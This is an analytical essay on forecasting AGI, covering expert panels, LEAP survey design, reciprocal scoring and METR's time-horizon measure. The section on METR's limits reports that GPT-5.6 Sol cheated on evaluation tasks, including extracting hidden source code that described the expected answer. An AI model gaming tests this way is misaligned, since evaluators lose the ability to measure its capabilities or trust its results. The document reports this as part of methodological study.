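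### Whether short-range skill carries over

Tetlock and his colleagues also scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about world politics over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time for the border predictions. So expertise can improve long-range forecasts in one subject without improving them in another.

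AGI is harder to forecast than the spread of nuclear weapons or changes in borders. A forecaster in 1988 could look at how many countries had tried to build nuclear weapons, how long they had taken and how many had given up. Borders and nuclear arsenals also change slowly. AGI has no earlier cases, and the abilities of AI systems change from one year to the next.

People may also forecast differently when they don't expect to find out whether they were right. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not especially extreme short-range ones. It suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when there is less risk that the result will embarrass them. If so, a good short-range record would show how someone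 forecasts when they expect to be checked, which might not be how they forecast AGI. But the pattern could also have a more innocent explanation, because someone who expects AI progress to accelerate should make ordinary forecasts for next year and extreme ones for 2100.

Karger's later project brought together people who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 25% and skeptics who put it at about 0.1%, to find short-range questions whose answers would narrow the gap between them. Both groups stated how they would revise their estimates if certain events did or didn't happen by 2030. The best question was expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

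This suggests that the argument about risk may not be settled by 2030, but AGI dates may be easier to test. The two sides gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI will outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They also gave fairly similar chances that AI will cause a disaster such as human extinction within the next 1,000 years, with the worried group at 40% and the skeptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such a disaster might come, and a mathematics exam can't test that. Test results are more relevant to when AI will reach human level. In the tournament, the group that predicted later AGI dates also gave lower probabilities to all four AI results, so those results are weak evidence against its dates.

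#### One error or many

Benjamin Todd's comparison showed that forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since the tournament, and the researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey also underestimated it. Together with the four tournament results, this looks like strong evidence that forecasters' AGI dates are too late.

Someone who trusts the later dates can reply that these misses may all come from one error. A forecaster who underestimates how quickly language models will improve will be wrong about mathematics, reading and general knowledge at once, so twenty failed forecasts would contain little more information than one. That error also need not carry over to forecasts of AGI. As one tournament team argued, a technology that will eventually level off can look exponential for years, and nobody can tell from the early part of the curve when it will level off.

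The reply works well for the 2022 forecasts, which people made before they had seen ChatGPT, but less well for later ones. By 2025 forecasters had seen the earlier misses and could have corrected for them, yet they underestimated AI again. The tournament participants don't seem to underestimate technology in general, since they expected too much from hydrogen and carbon capture.

The repeated misses are therefore a reason for both experts and superforecasters to move their AGI dates earlier, but they don't show by how much. Nobody has a tested way to convert an error on MATH or MMLU into a number of years, and AI researchers' 2016 forecasts were too early for folding laundry but much too late for proving theorems.

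#### AI systems as forecasters

By 2024 Karger and his colleagues had written a working paper, which Rodriguez and Harris list, on how language-model assistants improve people's forecasts. Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. If so, they could ease one problem with human records, which is that a person can answer perhaps only a few hundred questions a year. An AI system can answer thousands, enough to measure its calibration separately for politics, economics and AI. The questions would have to be about events after its training, because otherwise it may have read the answers.

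An AI system with an excellent record of forecasting elections a month away would, like a superforecaster, still have no record on AGI. It would have learned from human writing, including the surveys and medians that people already quote, so its date for AGI might repeat those forecasts rather than be independent.

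## A panel of experts that votes on whether AGI exists

In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute let one philosopher, Nick Bostrom, decide whether AGI existed. In its current project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a majority of a large panel of experts must agree that AGI exists. The same panel makes the forecasts, so its members are predicting how they and their colleagues will vote.

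### Who is on the panel and who settles its questions

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The institute has sent out a survey of five or six questions roughly every month since June 2025, and pays experts $2,000 a year if they complete every survey. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

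About 28% of the experts who took part have ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those the institute invited, and 8% work at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. The institute weights the answers to correct for both differences and finds that its results hardly change. But weighting can't correct for any difference in outlook between the lab employees who joined and those who declined.

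LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can show whether individuals have changed their minds, which the AI Impacts surveys mostly can't. In spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters repeated a forecast from nine months earlier about AI's effect on society by 2040. They used a scale on which 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

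The institute settles most questions with published data, such as ride-hailing companies' reports on driverless trips. Where no data exist, it plans to ask the panelists for their best estimate on the day the question is due to be settled and treat their answer as the truth. Nobody publishes an official statistic on whether AGI exists, so the institute would score forecasts against the panel's vote.

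A large panel gives some protection against the quirks of a single judge. If each of 339 people has a 55% chance of judging correctly whether AGI exists, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But experts read the same papers and try the same systems, so they will probably make many of the same mistakes, and adding more experts won't correct these shared mistakes.

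The panel also has to last for decades. The experts who answered the first survey were 37 years old on average and would be about 112 in 2100, so any vote late in the century will have to come from people who have not been chosen yet.

### The definition and the dates

In the survey of April and May 2026, the institute defined AGI as a commercially available AI system that meets both of these conditions:

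- It can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, across all sectors, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that person's job. The standard is how well people performed in 2025.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor.

Several details make this definition easier to apply than most. Using 2025 performance keeps the standard fixed even as people get better at their jobs with AI's help. The 10% allowance prevents a few awkward tasks in each job from delaying the ruling indefinitely. But the system must qualify in *every* mainly non-physical occupation, so failing in just one could still delay the ruling. A system that a company keeps in house doesn't count, however capable it is.

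A footnote in the institute's summary instead defines the arrival of AGI as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This definition raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the best, drops the cost limit and no longer mentions every occupation. It also depends on what the system does, whereas the question asks when the panel will agree that AGI exists. The published dates probably refer to the longer version, because it reads like a survey question and the footnote reads like a loose paraphrase.

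The institute asked for the probability that more than half the panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this will happen if it does. The median probability was 80% among both experts and superforecasters. Assuming the panel agrees before 2100, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of agreement by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

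The assumption matters because 2050 is not the year by which experts give AGI an even chance. Let G(t) be the chance of a yes vote by year t if one happens before 2100. The overall chance is then

F(t) = 0.8 × G(t)

which gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. For F(t) to reach 50%, G(t) has to reach 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so on a straight line between those points the experts' overall median is about 2057. By the same calculation, superforecasters give about 40% by 2047, roughly twice the chance that the tournament's superforecasters gave to Bostrom affirming AGI by 2050.

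These combined figures are approximate because multiplying two medians doesn't always give the median of the products. Suppose three experts give AGI a 90%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, they give it a 30%, 80% and 50% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives 27%, 64% and 20%, with a median of 27%. The institute could avoid this problem by combining each person's answers before taking a median.

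The experts' forecast of 2057 is 15 years later than the 2042 date AI Impacts found for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although LEAP's definition looks easier to meet in most respects. HLMI includes physical work, allows no exceptions and has to be cheaper than human labor. LEAP's definition is stricter only in setting the human standard at the 90th percentile. The different mix of experts probably doesn't explain the gap, since Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Some panelists may expect their colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI has arrived, so the date they forecast for the vote would be later than the date they expect AGI to arrive.

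### Predicting a verdict instead of the event

The difference between an event and a vote about it had already caused problems in LEAP's first survey, in summer 2025. That survey described three possible levels of AI capability at the end of 2030. In the "slow progress" scenario, AI is a useful assistant, and in "moderate progress" it is an effective collaborator. In "rapid progress", it can surpass the best human workers, do years of research in days, weeks or months, and outperform every freelance software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030.

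On average, the experts answered 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The white paper reported the first figure as the *chance* of rapid progress. The blogger titotal showed in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* that this confuses three things: the probability that progress is rapid, the probability that most panelists say so, and the share of panelists who say so.

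Titotal's example is someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, this person gives the panel a 90% chance of saying "rapid". If it doesn't, they still give the panel a 20% chance of saying "rapid". The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

so a person who believes 23% should forecast 36%. The panel needn't be biased for this to happen. If it has a 10% chance of error in either direction, the forecast is still 28%. Such a panel pulls forecasts toward 50% from both sides, and someone who is 77% sure of rapid progress should give only a 72% chance that the panel will agree.

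Predicting the share of votes gives another number. Titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 will choose it if progress isn't. With a 23% chance of rapid progress, the best forecast depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13, or about 21 people (37%). If the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the result, it is the median outcome, 13 people (23%).

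Titotal's post instead gives 20 people (35%) and 11 people (20%). Those answers don't follow from the post's own figures. They would, allowing for rounding, if 11 people rather than 13 chose "rapid" when progress isn't rapid, so the 13 is probably a slip. The table uses the figures as published.

| What the same person is asked | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is it that most panelists will say "rapid"? | 36% |
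| What share will say "rapid", under squared error? | 37% |
| What share will say "rapid", under plain distance? | 23% |

The match between the first and last answers is a coincidence. With other numbers of votes they would differ.

The average share of votes equals the probability of rapid progress in one special case, when panelists are always unanimous and right, because the share will then be either 0% or 100%. But people may not answer with an average. Yarrow Bouchard's *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) compares the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance would naturally answer 100%, because that is the most likely result. If answers are scored by squared error, they should answer 51%, but few people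 work this out during a survey.

Nobody knows which question the panelists thought they were answering. The wording and scenarios fill three and a half pages, and the question isn't repeated at the end. One superforecaster on the panel said publicly that he had misread the question. The institute's team had described the result in ways that didn't match what was asked.

The institute accepted the criticism of its wording and corrected the report, which now gives the 23% as a forecast of how many panelists will say "rapid". It defended the question itself. Ezra Karger, its research director, argued that forecasts about the panel can be scored, and that a panel is more trustworthy than any one member. A panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still usefully predict how everyone else will vote. He also thought the error did not greatly affect the report, whose five main findings each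 rest on several pieces of evidence.

Karger's argument doesn't justify asking only about the panel. As titotal points out, a forecast of 50% could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panelists will answer at random. Titotal proposes asking people separately what they believe, what the panel's most common answer will be, and how many panelists will agree with them if they are right. The institute could score the last two answers and use them to interpret the first.

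The AGI question of 2026 avoids the worst of this confusion because it asks for the probability that a majority will vote yes, not the share of yes votes. The answers still depend on how much experts trust the panel, as well as on whether they expect AGI. If an expert thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong whether or not AGI exists, a forecast of 80% for a yes vote implies that the expert sees an 87.5% chance that AGI will exist by 2100.

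### A slow scenario that some people found fast

Bouchard originally complained that even the "slow" scenario assumes a lot of progress. By the end of 2030, AI in that scenario can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can write a three-minute song that listeners would judge as good as a major label's, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists could not choose anything slower. Bouchard argued that calling this "slow" could lead people to treat it as the minimum and shift all their forecasts toward faster progress.

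One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covers any world with less progress than the scenario describes. The author added that some respondents had the opposite objection and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. By the author's rule, a disappointing 2030 would count as "slow," but the wording may still have affected the panelists' answers. To measure that effect, the institute would have to give a random half of the panel a slower set of scenarios.

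The institute's earlier work shows how large such effects can be. In a survey it published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people were asked for a percentage. When the institute asked for odds of "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the median was 1 in 15 million. The report's author answered that this was a problem with measuring very small probabilities. That seems partly right, and forecasts between 20% and 50% should shift far less.

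The scenarios also combine abilities that may not develop together. In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032, so the slow scenario may be too optimistic about robots. It may also be too pessimistic about mathematics, because it assumes AI will rarely solve difficult problems in new ways. AI has already done better if the Navier–Stokes proof announced in September 2026 holds up. A panelist voting in 2030 may have to weigh excellent mathematics against unreliable robots, so two panelists who agree on the facts could vote differently.

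### Paying people to predict one another

The panel can settle a forecast about 2030 by voting in 2030, but the institute can't wait until 2057 to award prizes for forecasts about that year. For such questions, Karger and colleagues favor *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's judgments. The 2022 tournament used a version of this method.

In a simple form, the organizers divide forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. A person who predicts p when the median is m gets a penalty of (p − m)². The organizers can calculate the penalty as soon as both groups have answered, even if the event is decades away or nobody can ever observe it. A person who expects the other group to be careful and well informed can get a low penalty by working out the most accurate answer, because the others are likely to arrive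 at it too.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Karger and others, which found that forecasts under proper scoring rules were more accurate than forecasts without incentives. They also cite it as evidence that combined expert estimates of the kind LEAP plans to use as rulings look accurate in hindsight. But researchers can only measure accuracy on questions with known answers, so these results can't show that the method works for AGI, where experts have had no feedback on earlier forecasts. The institute is still running experiments to decide which method of this kind to use.

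Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement even when everyone is wrong. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test is small, and one reader put the score at five problems out of 15. Still, the best score for 2026 will be at least as high as the median expert expected for the end of 2030.

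Suppose one panelist had predicted 33% for 2026. That forecast would have been far better than the median when scored against the test. Under reciprocal scoring, with 14% as the other group's median, it would have been 19 points off, while a panelist who guessed the conventional 14% would have received a perfect score. A forecaster with better information than everyone else therefore has a reason to ignore that information. Forecasters could also settle on a number they all know, such as the Metaculus median, without thinking about AGI.

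A later vote is better protected against shared errors than reciprocal scoring, because panelists in 2030 will have seen what AI can do by then. But Murphy and colleagues say that when the panel supplies the answer to a question, the institute will probably reward panelists by comparing their answers with one another's. If it used reciprocal scoring for this, a panelist who thought AGI had arrived but expected most colleagues to say it hadn't would earn more by predicting their answer. The institute would need to collect each panelist's own verdict separately, or its ruling could reflect what panelists expected each other to say rather than what they believed.

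### A forecast that needs no vote

The spring 2026 survey also included a question that the panel doesn't have to settle. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, publishes an 80% time horizon for leading models. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes 80% of the time. The three groups' median forecasts for the longest horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 3.5 hours.

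On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away. It was 18 minutes below the experts' median and 24 minutes below the superforecasters'. Anyone who answered in the last few days could have looked up this result before making a forecast.

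We can learn little from this result about which group forecasts best, because the three medians are only half an hour apart. The groups disagree far more about when a model will reach eight hours.

The experts' answers to the two questions, like the public's, are hard to reconcile. The horizon has to double about every seven months to go from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 by the end of 2026, but then only once every two and a half to three and a quarter years to reach eight hours in 2030. Some experts may expect a sharp slowdown after 2026, but the superforecasters' median of 2028 requires a much milder one, with a doubling every 10 to 20 months. If a model reaches eight hours by the end of 2028, which can be checked without asking the panel, the superforecasters will have been closer than the experts.

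## METR's time horizon as a measure of progress

Anyone can check whether a model reaches an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, but it is less clear what we could conclude about AGI if one did. That depends on how well the horizon marks progress. People have to be able to measure a progress marker and agree on the result, and developers shouldn't be able to raise the score without making their systems more capable. The marker also has to stay usable for about as long as the period the forecasts cover, and people who disagree about dates have to accept some argument that links a particular score to AGI.

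Most benchmarks don't last long enough to track long-term progress. Sarma and colleagues note that leading ones often saturate within two years of release. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best system solved about 5% of them. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, the news outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

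Scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether systems can fix bugs in real software, aren't a reliable upper or lower limit on ability. According to The Decoder, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, which makes them look better than they are.

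METR's time horizon has no maximum score, so it can keep rising as long as METR can find longer tasks. METR reports it in hours, which people can understand even if they have never seen the test.

### How METR calculates a horizon

METR starts with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can under the same instructions as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. If METR has no successful attempt, a researcher estimates the length.

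METR then gives each model tools and runs it on every task several times, usually six or eight. Each attempt passes or fails, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. The final step is to fit a logistic curve, which falls from near 100% on short tasks toward zero on long ones. METR (2026) gives the formula in a review of its own statistics, and it simplifies to

p(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

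where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each model. When t = h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and a steeper curve (a larger β) brings the two horizons closer together.

For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes. These horizons imply a β of about 0.6. The curve predicts 98% success on one-minute tasks, 40% on 24-hour tasks and 22% on 100-hour tasks. METR can't check the last figure because it has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

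A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, though it is often misread as how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish much faster than people. The chance of success at that length is about 50% on average, but it varies from task to task. METR's example is GPT-5, which had an older estimated horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

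### From minutes to hours

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | March 2026 correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | Before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | Before |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | Before |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | Before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | After |
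| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | After |

The correction removed a statistical penalty that had made every curve slightly too shallow. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The growth from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is therefore probably a little larger than the table shows.

The choice of tasks can matter more than that correction. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with the current 228. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and the estimate for the first version of GPT-4 fell by 35%. The trend became steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

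| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure in the last column is based partly on old results because METR didn't retest the oldest models. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months. But Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the original plot showed a doubling every four months, which is close to the trend since 2023.

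One reason to doubt the faster rates is that multiplying the human time for a task by ten may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A model that improved only a little could therefore move from a three-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one and appear to have improved tenfold.

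That could have inflated growth in 2023 and 2024, when the best models were crossing this stretch, but it doesn't explain the growth that followed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet already had a time horizon of an hour, and a year later Opus 4.6 had one of 12 hours, which is 3.6 doublings at about 100 days each. This calculation uses only two models and mixes figures from before and after the correction, but recent growth still seems to have been fast even where the tasks were hard.

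### Where the measurement gave out

By spring 2026 METR had few tasks left that were hard enough to test the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. METR's review suggests that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest recorded times are also likely to be too high, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time was overestimated. METR's rough correction for this lowers Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR considers any reduction from zero to 60% possible for the leading models.

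A few tasks can also change the result a lot. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, so it checked whether models did better on those. Leaving them out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of five tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine.

A more reliable model can look less capable if it is judged only by its 50% time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, which flattened the curve fitted to its results. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

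METR publishes the uncertainty in its estimates. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) cites an earlier estimate for Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The note's writer has "no idea" whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

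The next problem was cheating. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had run in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated three 50% horizons from the same set of runs:

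| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, but this may understate a model's ability, since it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as doing the work. Discarding them left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three results robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that if the 270-hour estimate were right, the model would have an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks.

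METR has since broadened its tests. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5's capabilities on five difficult tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to rate. On November 20, it published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and that progress on some abilities is still exponential.

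Models did less impressively on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't find any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates the newest models' evaluation designs as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings can capture improvement on work that can't be checked automatically, but they depend on METR's judgment and aren't expressed in hours. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

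### From a horizon to a date

To turn the time horizon into a forecast of AGI, someone has to choose a starting point, a doubling time and a length of task that counts as AGI. Kokotajlo's forecasts rely on a version of this step. If the horizon is now H hours, the target is T hours and the doubling time is d days, then

waiting time = d × log₂(T/H)

A work-year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, and reaching three work-years takes another 1.6. The table gives the waiting time in years from March 2026.

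| Target | Doublings from 16 hours | 89 days each | 131 days each | 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| One work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.6 |

The dates run from January 2027 to autumn 2030. Tripling the target from one work-year to three adds only 5 to 10 months, because the growth is exponential. The choice of doubling time matters more, since it moves the date for the one-work-year target by two years. The decision about cheating also matters, because the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, or 1.1 to 2.5 years. Two people could therefore use the same test of the same model and the same growth rate but publish dates more than a year apart if they treat cheating differently.

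The growth rate may not stay constant either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes another METR investigation, which found that Anthropic's scores on a broad capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI itself. If time horizons across the industry also start growing faster, the dates in the table are too late. There is also a theoretical reason to expect faster growth at some point. A system that could complete any intellectual project a person could, however long, would have an infinite time horizon, which growth at a constant doubling time can never reach.

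None of this shows that one work-year is the right target. The argument for it is that a system able to finish a year-long project could take over work that companies now give to experienced employees. But METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Much of a person's working year consists of short tasks in this sense. A system with a horizon of a few days might therefore be able to replace that person, while one with a horizon of several years might fail to because it can't learn the job or work with colleagues.

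Sarma and colleagues use long tasks more cautiously. They suggest that once AI can complete "multiweek software engineering projects" by itself, governments should revise plans that assume AGI is far off. They don't claim that such a system would be AGI, which makes their proposal easier to defend, but applying it still requires a working measurement. Two working weeks are 80 hours, and METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was either well below that or more than three times as long, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

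### Tidy tasks and the 50% bar

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas most office work involves other people, unstated goals and knowledge of past events. METR acknowledges this limitation. It compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says that even an eight-hour horizon wouldn't let AI automate all jobs. Its researchers found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

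METR has replied to complaints about its narrow choice of subjects by saying that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for anyone using the software horizon to predict when AGI will arrive, because AGI has to cover most or all cognitive work, and the slowest fields could determine the date. A field whose horizon is 100 times shorter than software's is 6.6 doublings behind. If it improves at the same rate as software, it will reach any given length 1.6 to 3.6 years later.

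The 50% bar also seems low, because few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which in the original paper was about five times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes. From there, reaching a one-year horizon would take 2.3 years if the horizon doubles every 89 days and 5 years if it doubles every 196 days, which is 7 to 15 months longer than at the 50% bar.

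For many jobs, even an 80% success rate is too low. METR says it can't measure a 99% horizon accurately because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend. The curve for Opus 4.6 implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds. That number is unreliable because the curve fits the easiest tasks badly, but it shows how far the headline figure is from the reliability people expect of a calculator or a payroll system.

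The strongest evidence on this point comes from AI companies' own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. A METR curve drawn through Mythos Preview's two horizons, with the 50% point at 16 hours, would predict about 81% and 71%. The comparison mixes models and ways of estimating human time, but the gap is large, even though OpenAI's figures are seven months newer.

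Naam uses data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart overestimate what AI can do in real work by a large and growing margin. He reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of the chart predict. He doesn't blame METR, which he credits with trying to fix the problem.

He seems to be right about the level, but the evidence on growth depends on the success rate required. Suppose we treat OpenAI's two groups of tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, and fit METR's curve to the published rates. The 50% horizon then rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is within the range of METR's own trends. The 80% horizon from the same two curves rises only from 13 minutes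 to 16. The 80% figures are shaky because they extend the curves to tasks much shorter than those in the data, but they show how the same results can support both the claim that the horizon is still growing exponentially and the claim that it is hardly growing.

OpenAI's averages also combine kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and on 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If the mix of work changes, the average can rise or fall without any change in the agents. OpenAI's measurement is more realistic than METR's, but it is harder to check because outsiders can't rerun it.

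### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute uses a method called *conditional trees* to find early questions whose answers are more informative about a distant event. Its researchers ask experts which observable events in the next few years would most change their minds. Forecasters then estimate how likely each early event is, and how likely the distant event is if the early one happens and if it doesn't. The questions form a tree because the best second question may depend on the answer to the first. For example, if horizons on tidy software tasks keep doubling, the next question may be whether success on messy research tasks is rising too, but if they stop doubling, it may be more useful to ask why.

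The Brier score gives one way to compare such questions. Let p be the probability of the early event, a the chance of AGI by 2040 if it happens, and b the chance if it doesn't. Learning the answer lowers the forecaster's own expected Brier score for AGI by

p(1 − p)(a − b)²

The table shows three invented questions for someone who now gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance.

| Early event by the end of 2028 | p | a | b | Expected improvement |
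|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 80% time horizon passes 40 hours | 50% | 55% | 45% | 0.0025 |
| AI completes most week-long research tasks inside companies | 25% | 71% | 43% | 0.0147 |
| AI runs a large company without human help | 1% | 99% | 49.5% | 0.0024 |

For this forecaster, the second question is about six times as informative as the first. A yes to the third would be almost decisive, but it is so unlikely that the question is no more informative overall than the one about METR's horizon.

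Like other forecasts of opinion, the method is weak because people have to predict how they would react to evidence they haven't seen. Someone who promises to move from 50% to 71% may find reasons not to when the evidence arrives. Even sincere answers may settle little, as in Karger's project on AI risk. If two forecasters gave the early event the same probability, its outcome can't favor one over the other.

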